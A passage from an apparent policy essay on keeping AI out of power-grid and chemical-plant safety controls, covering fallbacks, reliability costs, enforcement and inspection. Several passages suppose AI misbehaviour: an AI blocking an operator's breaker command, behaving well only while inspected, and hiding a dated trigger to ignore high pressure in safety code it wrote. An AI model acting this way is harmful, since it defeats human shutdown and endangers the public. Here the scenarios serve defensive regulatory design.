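| Correcting a chlorine dose | Up to several hours, if the tanks hold safe water | An operator with a hand test and a dosing chart |
| Forecasting tomorrow's demand | Several hours | Staff using past demand and a weather forecast |

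For failures that develop within seconds, Bainbridge called for a reliable automatic response, "whatever the investment needed". She argued that nobody should build the process if such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. For somewhat slower failures, operators can sometimes gain time with a few actions they have practised until they can do them without thinking.

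The conventional fallback has to be ready before the AI fails. Suppose an AI controls a 50-megawatt battery that helps hold the grid at 60 hertz. A simple controller beside the battery could follow a fixed rule, supplying 10 megawatts for every 0.1 hertz the frequency falls below 60, or 30 megawatts at 59.7 hertz. The controller would take over automatically if the AI's commands stopped or went outside set limits. The operator's override would also switch the battery to this rule, because nobody could adjust its output by hand quickly enough.

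Some processes are too difficult for people to control only because the AI runs them so close to their limits. An AI might run a distillation column at 95% of its capacity, while an operator could safely manage 70%. The override should then use a fixed sequence that engineers have tested to reduce the flow before it hands over control. The plant would make less product for a while, but the operator would be able to control the process.

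## What does excluding AI cost in reliability?

Operating without AI requires drills and conventional backups. If a rule excludes AI altogether, the operator also loses whatever the AI did well in normal operation. The size of that loss depends on what the rule covers, and critics and supporters often have different rules in mind. A supporter may only want to keep neural networks out of a breaker's trip circuit, while a critic may be worried about losing AI demand forecasts.

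In the table, each rule also includes the exclusions in the rows above it.

| Where the rule excludes AI | What operators lose | What they can still use |
|---|---|---|
| The final trip | Detectors that might catch faults ordinary relays miss | Learned control, forecasts and alarm tools |
| All real-time control | Learned control of batteries, voltages and industrial processes | Forecasts and advice |
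| Every tool that informs operators | Forecasts, alarm ranking and automated inspection | Conventional automation and people |

The narrowest rule would reduce reliability very little today, because few relays use machine learning. PSRC's *Practical Applications of Artificial Intelligence / Machine Learning in Power System Protection* (2023), a report by an engineering committee on relays, describes widespread use as at a very early stage. One of its two working examples is a neural network that checks whether an arc has gone out before a breaker puts a line back into service. The narrow rule would mainly limit what future relays could do.

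### Faults that ordinary relays miss

If a wire falls on dry ground or a branch touches a line, only a few amps may escape, too little for an ordinary overcurrent relay to distinguish from normal changes in demand. Engineers call this a high-impedance fault. It can start a fire or electrocute someone without tripping the relay.

The California utility PG&E and the relay maker SEL staged 22 high-impedance faults on working power lines. *New Revealing of High-Impedance Fault Testing on Normally Loaded Distribution Feeders* (Fitzgerald, Tuccillo and colleagues, 2025) reports that most freshly cut branches took 10 to 20 minutes to draw enough current to trip the test equipment. One branch caught fire after 12 minutes at only a quarter of an amp. But a wire lowered onto damp gravel immediately drew 7.5 amps.

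When a branch touches a power line, there is time for an AI tool to raise an alarm and for an operator to open the breaker remotely, so a rule that kept AI out of only the trip would do little harm. But a fallen wire may start a fire before anyone reads the alarm, so keeping AI out of the trip could do real harm in that case.

The equipment maker Eaton has developed a machine-learning detector for both kinds of fault. It runs on equipment beside the line and needs no communications link. An Eaton engineer writes in T&D World's *Harnessing AI for Wildfire Prevention* (2025) that the detector was more than 90% accurate in laboratory tests and that utilities were trying it on their lines. *AI Could Snuff Out Wildfires One Power Line at a Time* (Bersine, 2025), an article from the US national laboratory that worked on the project, calls the neural networks "all but ready for real power systems".

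That may be optimistic, because the laboratory trained the networks on simulated faults built from Eaton's tests and utilities' data. Fitzgerald and colleagues explain that many earlier detection methods disappointed in the field because engineers had developed them on laboratory data that didn't include customers' normal demand on the line.

An accuracy figure is also of little use without a false-alarm rate. Suppose a utility has 1,000 lines with 1,000 customers each, and every ten years each line has one dangerous fault that ordinary relays miss. The detector catches 90 of the resulting 100 faults a year. If it also trips each line once a year when there is no fault, only about one in 12 of its trips is for a real fault. At two hours per false trip, the average customer loses two hours of power a year. If the detector may trip lines only on the 30 days with the worst fire danger, and raises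 an alarm on other days, the loss falls to about 10 minutes.

### The conventional alternatives

An AI detector should be compared with a conventional detector designed for the same job. In the early 2000s Pepco, the utility for Washington, DC, began a pilot of several hundred relays with a module for detecting fallen wires, according to *Recent Utility Experience with High Impedance Fault Detection* (2020). Pepco first used them only for alarms, and let them trip the line after the alarms had matched reports from the field. Kistler, Heleniak and colleagues describe similar successes at PPL Electric in *Practical Experience With High-Impedance Fault Detection in Distribution Systems—Continued*. No method detects every fallen wire, and Advanced Grid Institute's *Lessons learned in the detection of low energy events* (2025) explains that detection depends on the surface the wire lands on. Nobody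 seems to have published a field comparison between these relays and machine learning.

PG&E has also made its ordinary relays in high-fire-risk areas much more sensitive, so they trip sooner and at lower currents. PG&E's *2025 WMP Annual Implementation Report* counts 57 reportable ignitions in those areas in 2025, the fewest on record and about 58% below the three years before the settings were fully in place. Tree trimming and weather probably account for some of the drop.

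The average PG&E customer lost power for 96 minutes in 2015 and 276 minutes in 2024, according to the PG&E Independent Safety Monitor, which reports to California's utility regulator. The monitor attributes the increase to the sensitive settings, deliberate shutoffs on dangerous days, and a shift of spending from reliability to fire prevention. The figure fell to about 224 minutes in 2025. The monitor treats outages as a safety problem because they affect hospitals, people who need electrical medical equipment, and homes that pump water from wells.

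This may be the best opportunity for AI in protection. A detector that could reliably tell a burning branch from a harmless disturbance might preserve most of the fire-safety benefit and spare customers an hour or two of outages a year. Nobody has shown this on a real grid yet.

### Learned relays and emergency control in simulations

Machine learning has detected ordinary simulated faults very well. In *Protection-Oriented Assessment of Machine Learning-Based Fault Detection in Power Systems*, Oelhaf, Kordowich and colleagues (2026) tested three learned detectors on 9,022 simulated faults on a 90-kilovolt line. They set every detector to give a false alarm in about one in 1,000 fault-free 20-millisecond periods. The best learned detector missed 0.007% of the periods with a fault and the worst missed 1.99%, while a simple method based on current missed 38.29%.

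The simple method is a weak baseline. It measures imbalance between the line's three phases, so it can't reliably detect a fault that affects all three equally. The researchers also didn't tune it as engineers would tune a real relay. The simulated faults had a resistance of at most 10 ohms, while the faults that start fires often have hundreds or thousands of ohms. The best detector was about 9 milliseconds faster than the simple method, but a breaker takes several times that long to open.

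AI's measured advantage is much smaller in emergency control. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Multi-Stage Cascading Failure Mitigation* (2025) trained a controller to adjust generators as a simulated grid began to fail. The controller saved a small grid in 95.5% of runs, compared with 93.3% for the best fixed rule, which ran every generator at full power. It saved a larger grid in 97.8% of runs, compared with 97.0% for the best fixed rule there, which ran every generator at half power.

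If a real grid faced such an emergency once every ten years, the 2.2-point advantage on the small grid would prevent about one blackout every 450 years. The 0.8-point advantage on the larger grid could easily be due to chance, since the test had only 1,000 runs. The learned controller was more consistent across the two grids, though. Full power, the best rule on the small grid, saved the larger one only 8.4% of the time. An operator who relied on a fixed rule would therefore have to choose it carefully.

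Better conventional methods narrow the gap further. In *Preventive Energy Management for Distribution Systems Under Uncertain Events* (2024), conventional optimisation kept slightly more customers supplied than reinforcement learning did, although the learned method needed less computing and adapted more easily. In *Wide-Area Feedback Control for Renewables-Heavy Power Systems* (2025), a learned controller and one that engineers designed from a model of the grid both damped the grid's oscillations.

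On this evidence, keeping AI out of emergency control would reduce reliability only slightly today. Keeping it out of all real-time control would mean giving up more, because the ban would also cover ordinary industrial processes. For example, the Japanese chemical plant that reported using 40% less steam under AI control would have to go back to adjusting valves by hand.

### What a worse forecast costs

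The broadest rule, a ban on AI that informs operators, would remove tools that many grid operators already use or plan to use. CIGRE's *The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of work by an international association of grid engineers, highlights five uses that the ban would cover: forecasting renewable power, checking whether the grid could survive a fault, handling alarms, inspecting equipment and relieving overloaded lines.

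Alarm handling matters most in an emergency. Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues (2021), in *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms*, note that a major disturbance can set off hundreds or thousands of alarms. Fixed rules can group some of them, but an operator without a good summary may take longer to find the most important one.

ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, uses machine learning to forecast how much charge the state's batteries will hold, in five-minute steps for the next two hours and hourly steps for the next week. It is also developing a tool to find errors in market prices. Its existing rule-based checks could miss some of these errors for more than six months. Other uses, such as warning operators when a forecast is likely to be wrong, are still only possibilities.

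Few grid operators seem to publish how much machine learning has improved their forecasts, so this example uses invented numbers. Suppose a grid has a demand of 50,000 megawatts, and its forecast has a typical error (one standard deviation) of 2% with AI and 3% without it. The operator keeps enough generation in reserve to cover two standard deviations.

- With AI: 2 × 2% × 50,000 = 2,000 megawatts
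- Without AI: 2 × 3% × 50,000 = 3,000 megawatts

At $10 per megawatt per hour, the extra 1,000 megawatts costs $87.6 million a year (1,000 × $10 × 8,760 hours). If demand averages 50 gigawatts, that is about $2 a year for a household that uses 10,000 kilowatt-hours. The estimate depends heavily on the assumed improvement, and falls to $17.5 million a year if AI reduces the error by only 0.2 percentage points.

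An operator who lost the AI forecast and didn't buy more reserve would run a less reliable grid. If forecast errors follow a normal distribution, demand exceeds the forecast by more than the reserve in about 200 hours a year with AI and 800 without it. Most of these shortfalls wouldn't cause blackouts, because the operator could start other plants or buy power from neighbours, but some might.

A rule limited to the paths for tripping and restoring equipment wouldn't cause any of this, because the operator could keep using the AI forecast. These problems are therefore a strong argument against the broadest rule only.

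### The costs of keeping AI

A fair estimate should also include the failures that occur when AI is kept. In the simulations by Oelhaf and colleagues, the learned detectors gave at least one false alarm after the fault had ended in 11.3% to 16.8% of cases. The false-alarm rate for any single period was tiny, but each case contained hundreds of overlapping periods. A relay that acted on such an alarm could disconnect a healthy line. The simple method did slightly worse, at 19.1%, so the problem isn't unique to AI. Requiring several alarms in a row would probably help, but it would slow the response somewhat.

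PSRC also calculates that if a major grid used the technology widely, even a 99.9% success rate would mean dozens of wrong or missing trips a day. Conventional relays make mistakes too. PSRC cites a survey of four utilities with yearly misoperation rates of 9.5% to 52.6% on their 345-kilovolt equipment, presumably as a share of the times the relays operated. Relays with rates this high can still cause few unnecessary outages, because almost all of the time they correctly do nothing.

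Failure in unfamiliar conditions is a more serious concern. Nadayil Kizhakkethil, Oelhaf and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Cross-Relay Generalization Failure in Machine Learning-Based Power System Protection*, trained a simple neural network on measurements from one relay and tested it at others on the same simulated grid. Its average false-alarm rate rose from 8.8% to 34.1%, and for the worst pairs of relays it averaged 90.8%. A standard overall score barely changed because the network also missed fewer faults, so a buyer who looked only at that score wouldn't have noticed the extra false alarms. The researchers caution that better models may degrade less.

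More training data would help, but real faults are rare. According to PSRC, the high-voltage lines of China's largest grid company have about one fault a year for every 310 kilometres. Engineers therefore train most models on simulations. PSRC expects a model to do poorly on kinds of fault that were not in its training data, whereas conventional relays fail "predictably" and are easier to correct.

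### When everyone uses the same model

A forecasting model that is better for each utility can still be worse for the grid as a whole. Suppose the 50-gigawatt system consists of ten equal utilities that share their reserves, and each has its own forecasting model with a typical error of 3%, or 150 megawatts. If the errors are unrelated, they partly cancel, and the combined error is 150 × √10, or about 474 megawatts. Covering two standard deviations takes about 950 megawatts of reserve.

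All ten then buy the same AI model, which reduces each utility's error to 100 megawatts. Because the model tends to be wrong everywhere at once, the errors now have a correlation of 0.5. The combined error is 100 × √(10 + 90 × 0.5), or about 742 megawatts, so the utilities need about 1,480 megawatts of reserve, over 50% more than before, even though each forecast is more accurate. In this example, the shared model increases the reserve needed once the correlation exceeds about 0.14.

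Real forecast errors are always related because neighbouring utilities have similar weather, so the actual difference would be smaller. A grid operator should still measure the combined error before every utility switches to the same vendor.

Shared models are more dangerous in protection than in forecasting. Utilities often put two relays on an important line in case one fails. PSRC notes that a second copy of identical software doesn't make the software more reliable, so two relays with the same neural network would probably miss the same unfamiliar fault. It would be better to pair a neural-network relay with a conventional one, even if the conventional relay were somewhat worse on its own.

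### Paying for two systems

AI retains most of its benefit when it operates under a conventional limit or backup. PSRC advises utilities to have a "plan B" wherever a failure could endanger the grid. An operator could, for example, run a conventional forecast every day alongside the AI forecast. If the two differed by more than 5%, the operator would hold enough reserve for the higher one until someone found the reason for the difference.

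To keep the backup in working order, the operator could rely on it alone for one day a month. The extra 1,000 megawatts of reserve on those 12 days would cost about $2.9 million a year, and three staff and their software might add $600,000. The total of $3.5 million is about 4% of what it would cost the operator to give up the AI forecast completely.

Backups for equipment can be cheaper still. If a utility with 60 substations adds a conventional controller to each for $40,000, and the controllers last 15 years, it pays $160,000 a year. Two technicians who spend a day a year testing each one, at $60 an hour, add about $58,000. (All these prices are illustrative.)

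A utility will be tempted to cut the tests because skipping them seems to have no effect. If a controller develops a hidden fault about once in ten years, testing it every five years instead of every year raises the share of time it is out of action from about 5% to about 21%. A backup can also go out of date without breaking. A forecasting formula from before the data centres arrived may run without errors but be wrong by thousands of megawatts, and staff who never use it may have forgotten how to correct it.

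PSRC recommends regularly comparing an AI system with a non-AI one, mainly to improve the AI. The comparison would also show when the non-AI system had begun to perform worse than the AI, which is a good reason to do it regularly.

AI also costs money to maintain. ERCOT expects it will need to keep adjusting its models as the grid changes, and says few of its staff are prepared to develop and use machine-learning software. An operator who excluded AI would save this money, but a good forecast is probably worth much more.

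### Would exclusion cost lives?

The case against exclusion is strongest for fires and fallen wires. Power lines have started fires that killed dozens of people, and a detector that disconnected a fallen wire in time could prevent such a fire. If AI becomes much better than any conventional relay at detecting fallen wires, excluding it will lead to avoidable deaths every few years, to guard against an AI emergency that may never happen.

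Conventional protection may also get worse as inverters replace spinning generators. Oelhaf, Kordowich and colleagues (2026) explain in *EvEMTBench* that solar farms, batteries and other equipment with inverters supply less current to a fault than spinning generators do. Many relays depend on that current to recognise a fault, so the conventional relays that a rule preserves may no longer protect the grid as well as they did when legislators wrote the rule.

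Suppose an AI detector would prevent one fire every ten years that kills 20 people. Excluding it would lead to an average of two more deaths a year. To offset those deaths, exclusion would have to reduce the yearly chance of a disaster that kills 10,000 people by 0.02 percentage points. Exclusion might well achieve such a small reduction, but nobody could measure it, while the people killed in fires would be identifiable.

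Protecting the shutdown path doesn't require giving up the detector. A rule can let AI trip a line as long as the AI can't prevent a conventional relay or a person from doing so. The same arrangement makes sense for chemical plants. That would save almost all the lives in this example. The AI could still cause a blackout by tripping too many lines, so a simple counter that it can't change should stop it after, say, three lines in an hour until an operator approves more.

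A rule that never lets AI block a trip gives up some of the benefit of AI, which could prevent unnecessary trips such as those from PG&E's sensitive settings. Some of the people who lose power in these trips would be those who depend on electrical medical equipment. A fixed rule that relaxes the settings on wet days would prevent some of the outages, but on a dry day it couldn't distinguish a harmless disturbance from a burning branch.

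Utilities could find out whether the restriction is worth keeping by running a model beside the relays for several fire seasons and recording which trips it would have blocked. They would need about 300 real faults without a mistake to be 95% confident that the model would block fewer than one in 100 necessary trips. One utility might take many years to collect that many dangerous faults, so several would have to pool their records.

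## Can these requirements be enforced as automation deepens?

Regulators can already enforce some separation between AI and emergency controls. But none of the main binding rules requires operators to test their controls with the AI off, so a utility could lose the ability to work without AI and still pass its inspections.

| Instrument | Does it bind? | Does it name AI? | Does it demand independence? | Does it require a test with the AI off? | Largest penalty |
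|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montana's 2025 law | Yes | Yes | No | No | None in the act |
| NERC standards | Yes, for the high-voltage grid | Not as a control-room tool | Partly, through network perimeters and backup control centres | No | $1,584,648 per violation per day |
| EU AI Act | From December 2027 for infrastructure | Yes | No | No | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| NIS2 and CER directives | Yes, through national laws | No | No | No | Set nationally; under NIS2, the maximum for essential entities must be at least €10 million or 2% of turnover |
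| IEC 61511 | Where a law or contract requires it | No | Yes | No, but the trip needs regular tests | None of its own |
| CISA's AI guide and CI Fortify | No | The AI guide does | Partly | No | None |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Not yet law | Yes | No | No | $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an order |

### What the penalties cover

eCFR's *Civil Monetary Penalty Inflation Adjustment* lists the maximum penalty FERC can impose for violating a grid reliability standard. A single violation that lasted a year could in theory bring a penalty of $578 million.

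The AI Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover for vendors and users that breach their duties for high-risk AI. The cap is the higher of the two figures for large companies and the lower for small ones. Giving the authorities false information can cost up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover. Each country decides how far to fine public bodies, so a city-owned water company might pay nothing.

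The AI Kill Switch Act, now before the U.S. Congress, has the largest daily penalties but also a generous exception. A violation caused by a "technical defect" doesn't count if the developer corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. Read literally, this means a developer could receive a shutdown order, find that its switch doesn't work, repair it three weeks later and owe nothing. At $20 million a day, the penalty for those three weeks could otherwise reach $420 million. Limiting the exception to defects that developers find in their own tests would be better, and would also give them a reason to run tests.

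### How an inspector would check

To enforce exclusion, an inspector has to find any AI inside the devices a utility has bought. A list of a device's software components may reveal a machine-learning library, but a vendor can build a small model into the firmware, where it looks like any other table of numbers. Reading the vendor's source code would help, but *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* points out that American sector regulators' rules typically apply to owners and operators, not to equipment suppliers, so the inspector may have no right to see the code. The EU AI Act has an advantage here because it binds vendors directly.

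A regulator without that power could still forbid utilities from installing a device in a shutdown path unless the vendor signs a statement that the device contains no trained model. A utility with 1,200 such devices might own only 40 different types, so a laboratory could take apart one of each. Inspectors would then compare digital fingerprints to check that the devices in the field run the same firmware as the ones the laboratory examined. If 5% of the devices run something else, a random sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

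Independence takes more work to check. The inspector starts at the breaker and works back through everything it shares with an AI system.

| What they share | What to look for | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Power | One supply or battery feeds both the AI server and the breaker's controller | Cut the AI server's supply, then open the breaker |
| Network | AI manages a firewall or telephone line on the command's route | Disconnect that route and send the command another way |
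| Data | Operators see readings that AI has cleaned up | Compare the screen with a meter at the site |
| Logins | A login service uses AI to block suspicious attempts | Log in with the service off |

These tests mostly show what happens when the AI goes offline. To check what a misbehaving AI could do, staff could take a breaker out of service and let a test program use the AI's account. The program would repeatedly send "close" commands and flood the network with messages while an operator tried to open the breaker. If the breaker stayed closed, the operator's control path would not be independent of the AI, even if the wiring diagram showed that it was.

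Fallback and demonstrated operation are easier to check, because the inspector can have the staff switch the AI off and watch. The inspector should choose the date and shift so that the utility can't schedule its best staff for the test. One pass is still weak evidence, even if the test lasts 72 hours. A utility with a 20% chance of failing any given drill would pass five in a row about a third of the time.

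The test also has to resemble real operation. FERC's *All Civil Penalty Actions* describes how two New York power companies, MPH Rockaway Peakers and Bayswater Peaking Facility, ran summer capability tests between November 2020 and September 2023 in configurations that differed from expected operations. They also sold more capacity than one of their units could provide. They admitted the violations and agreed to pay $185,000 in penalties and return $626,642 in overpayments. A utility could similarly cheat on an AI-off drill by doubling the staff or quietly reducing the load beforehand.

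### How compliance wears away

An inspector's findings may be out of date as soon as a vendor updates its software. Utilities already have trouble recording ordinary changes. NERC's *Compliance Monitoring and Enforcement Program and Organization Registration and Certification Program Mid-Year* (2025) lists CIP-010, the standard on change management, among the three cybersecurity standards with the most reported violations in the first half of 2025. NERC expects more violations of standards that cover frequent tasks, so the ranking doesn't prove that utilities are careless. But AI would make these tasks more frequent, and many changes to a model don't appear in the CIP-010 record.

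Exemptions for existing systems can last as long as the equipment. If controllers last 20 years and owners replace them at a steady rate, half the exempt ones will still be running after ten years. Some flexibility is reasonable, since old equipment can't always meet a new rule. When FERC approved 11 updated cybersecurity standards, it reduced the paperwork for companies that need alternative measures, but told NERC to maintain oversight. An exemption for an AI controller should also have an end date, after which the owner must replace the controller or add a conventional backup.

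Advisory tools can become controllers without anyone deciding they should. *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* describes an imagined case in which grid operators first find AI tools helpful, then depend on them, and finally let them control breakers because the tools are faster and make fewer mistakes. A rule that covers only AI with direct control would apply only at the last step, when the operators may already have lost the skills to work without it.

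A regulator could use control room logs to detect early on that operators have stopped checking an AI tool's recommendations. The time operators take to accept a recommendation is better evidence than how often they accept, because a 99% acceptance rate may just mean the tool is very good. If operators accept recommendations within two seconds, they aren't checking them, and the regulator should treat the tool as a controller.

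Another weakness is that vendors of infrastructure AI assess their own compliance with the AI Act, with no outside body involved. They must also register their systems, but at national level rather than in the largely public EU database that covers most other uses on the Act's high-risk list. This secrecy is sensible, because a public list of the AI in Europe's water networks could help attackers. But the Act doesn't require the register to list the sites where a system is installed, which is the information an inspector needs most. National regulators could get it by asking each critical entity for an inventory.

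### When AI writes the controls

Suppose an AI writes the program for a chemical plant's safety controller, chooses the pressure limit and drafts the hazard analysis. Engineers install the program and disconnect the AI. The controller passes an inspection for AI because it contains none, and it keeps running when staff switch off every AI tool in the plant. But a mistake in the AI's earlier work may still cause a pressure vessel to burst.

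Suppliers already sell tools for part of this work. Siemens's Industrial Copilot writes code for industrial controllers from plain-language instructions, and thyssenkrupp's automation business planned to roll it out worldwide from 2025. Rockwell Automation has a similar assistant. The standards bodies evidently expect the practice to reach safety systems too, since TS 22440 covers it. This is good evidence that AI writes some industrial control code, but there seems to be no public count of how much of that code runs in emergency shutdown systems.

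An inspector usually can't tell from a finished program whether AI wrote it. Under IEC 61508, suppliers are supposed to record the tools that generated their safety software, but an engineer who copies a chatbot's suggestion by hand may not think of the chatbot as one. A ban on AI authorship would therefore depend mostly on people being honest about their use of AI. It makes more sense to ask what reviewers could establish from the program, the settings and the analysis, whoever wrote them.

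A review can establish a lot about a small program. A trip with ten on-off inputs and no memory has only 1,024 possible combinations, and engineers can test them all. With 30 inputs there are about a billion, which would take 12 days to test at 1,000 a second. Timers and stored values add many more. Engineers can also prove mathematically that a property holds in every case, for example that the valve always closes when the pressure passes the limit. But if the AI also wrote the specification and got the limit wrong, the program could pass this proof and still close the valve at the wrong pressure.

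*AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* reports that when American nuclear plants adopted safety software that was too long to verify mathematically, many of their applications to the NRC discussed using performance tests instead. Such tests were reasonable for software in which people had made honest mistakes, but they would be less reassuring if an AI had deliberately hidden an instruction to ignore high pressure after a certain date, because ordinary tests would not trigger it.

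Settings are easier to check, since an engineer can recalculate them with a conventional program. If a line normally carries up to 800 amps and the smallest fault draws 2,000, the relay should trip somewhere in between. If an AI chose 1,950, the setting would be within that range but leave almost no room for measurement error. The reviewer therefore has to check the margin as well as the range.

Safety analyses are the hardest to review because the worst mistake is often a hazard that the analysis leaves out. A second team could list hazards without seeing the AI's list. Suppose the AI finds 50 hazards, the team finds 40, and 32 are on both lists. Together they have found 58. If the two searches were independent and all hazards were equally easy to find, the likely total is 50 × 40 ÷ 32, or about 62, so around four are still missing. More are probably missing, since people and AI may overlook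 the same unusual hazards.

Regulators should also check the reviewers, who may stop reading closely once the AI's work is usually right. An inspector could plant 20 errors in a large program before the review. If the reviewers find 14 of them and seven genuine errors, they are catching about 70%, and about three genuine errors probably remain. (Someone must then remove all 20 planted errors, of course.)

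None of these methods can show that a long program is free of deliberate tricks. The last-resort path should therefore have as little code as possible. Preferably it should have none, like a relief valve or a hand-operated switch, so that it doesn't depend on who wrote the software.

### Grid fines and overdue safety work

Enforcement of the grid standards depends heavily on companies reporting themselves. NERC and its regional bodies received 863 reports of possible violations in the first half of 2025, and companies had found nearly 80% of them through their own checks. Fewer than 10% of the cases processed in that period posed a moderate or serious risk. NERC reasonably regards a large number of self-reports as a sign of good internal checks. FERC's audits that year also found that most of the companies' security processes met the requirements, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *FERC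 Staff Audit Report Identifies CIP Standard Compliance Risks in FY2025*.

The closest existing duty to an AI-off test may be PRC-005, which requires utilities to maintain and test their protective relays. It had 89 reported violations in 2025, the most of any operations and planning standard, according to RTO Insider's *NERC Says Violation Backlog Dropped in 2025* (2026). Five cybersecurity standards together had more than 800. So utilities miss some relay tests and NERC learns of some missed tests, but these figures don't show how many go unreported.

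Self-reporting works badly when managers would rather hide a problem. In a 2020 audit, the Los Angeles Department of Water and Power left relevant material out of its answers and claimed the material couldn't be found. Senior staff knew this was untrue, and a consultant had warned that the omission might look like concealment. The utility reported itself only in June 2023 and in 2025 agreed to pay $350,000, according to the legal news site Mondaq. That is less than a quarter of the maximum penalty for one violation on one day. In another case, under FERC's market rules, Interstate Power and Light paid $70,000 after its affiliate misrepresented a turbine's status in a routine audit.

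Fines for technical failures are also usually far below the maximum. RTO Insider's *AEP, Springdale to Pay $180K in NERC Penalties* reports that two utilities paid a total of $180,000 over protective relay settings. Entergy's settlement was larger, at $1.25 million. According to RTO Insider's *Notice of Penalty (NOP)*, the regional enforcement body claimed that Entergy's staff had ignored several high-priority warnings, including one that led to customers losing power. If AI starts to produce such warnings, a fine like this would give operators another reason to follow the AI even when they doubt it.

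Suppose skipping a yearly AI-off drill saves a utility $50,000, and regulators catch one in ten utilities that skip it. The fine would have to exceed $500,000 for skipping the drill to lose money on average, ignoring bad publicity and the risk of a real emergency. Of the fines above, only Entergy's is that large. If regulators caught half the offenders, a fine of just over $100,000 would be enough, so more inspections may work better than a higher maximum fine.

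Safety work can suffer when it competes with production, as it has on offshore oil and gas platforms. Havtil, Norway's offshore safety regulator, reports that the backlog of preventive maintenance on fixed platforms nearly doubled in 2025, even though companies spent more hours on maintenance than in earlier years. Several platforms fell behind on safety-critical work. But some safety equipment that had previously fallen short was improving, perhaps because of better tests.

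In the UK, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) found about 25,800 hours of overdue safety-critical and environmentally critical work on seven of Apache's North Sea installations, according to The Press and Journal's *Health and safety chiefs slam North Sea firm for poor maintenance*. That is about 14 years of work for one person. Apache hadn't properly assessed the risk for more than 6,000 of those hours. In January 2023, inspectors found 12,852 hours of deferred safety-critical work on one Repsol Sinopec platform, Montrose, according to Energy Voice. HSE sent offshore operators 75 improvement notices in 2016 and 2017, and figures from the Department for Work and Pensions show that 38 of them concerned safety maintenance.

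Not all of this work is proof testing, but delays to proof tests matter because automatic checks miss some dangerous faults, as HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* explains. If the yearly test of the pressure-vessel trip slips to every 18 months, the expected interval between accidents falls from 2,000 years to about 1,300, with no noticeable change in daily operation.

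AI-off drills would probably be postponed even more readily than valve tests. A technician can often test a valve during planned maintenance, whereas a drill takes up a whole shift and may reduce output. Regulators should set a deadline for each drill and bar a utility that misses it from using the AI for the function being drilled until it has held the drill. Delay would then cost the utility money.

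### A ban or a test?

The best argument for banning AI from a control path is that a test covers only a few hours, and an AI that behaves well while an inspector is watching may behave badly six months later. A ban removes that risk for as long as the utility obeys it. It also keeps staff from becoming dependent on the AI. Clear limits can help suppliers too. According to *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure*, companies hesitate to invest in AI partly because regulators have given them little guidance.

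Supporters of performance tests can reply that banning AI from the control path doesn't show that the shutdown works. A breaker with no AI in its control path may still be rusted shut, or the only person who knew how to open it may have retired. A test would reveal either problem. It would also cover technology that nobody foresaw when the regulator wrote the rule.

A ban is better than testing for the final trip and the manual disconnect, because they involve few devices, conventional versions already exist, and a hidden AI model could do great harm. For forecasting, alarm handling and most daily control, a ban would cost too much and be very hard to police, so regulators should rely on tests.

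Even a test requires staff to know where the AI is, because they can't switch off a model they don't know they have. Regulators could avoid much of this problem by having the utility list the conventional equipment it needs for essential service, rather than the AI tools to turn off. Inspectors would examine only the listed equipment, and staff would disconnect everything else during the drill. If the hospital lost its supply, they would have found a dependence that was missing from the list.

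Regulators should not fine a utility for failing its first such drill, or utilities will design drills they can't fail. It would be better to fine a utility that hides the result or doesn't fix the problem by an agreed date.
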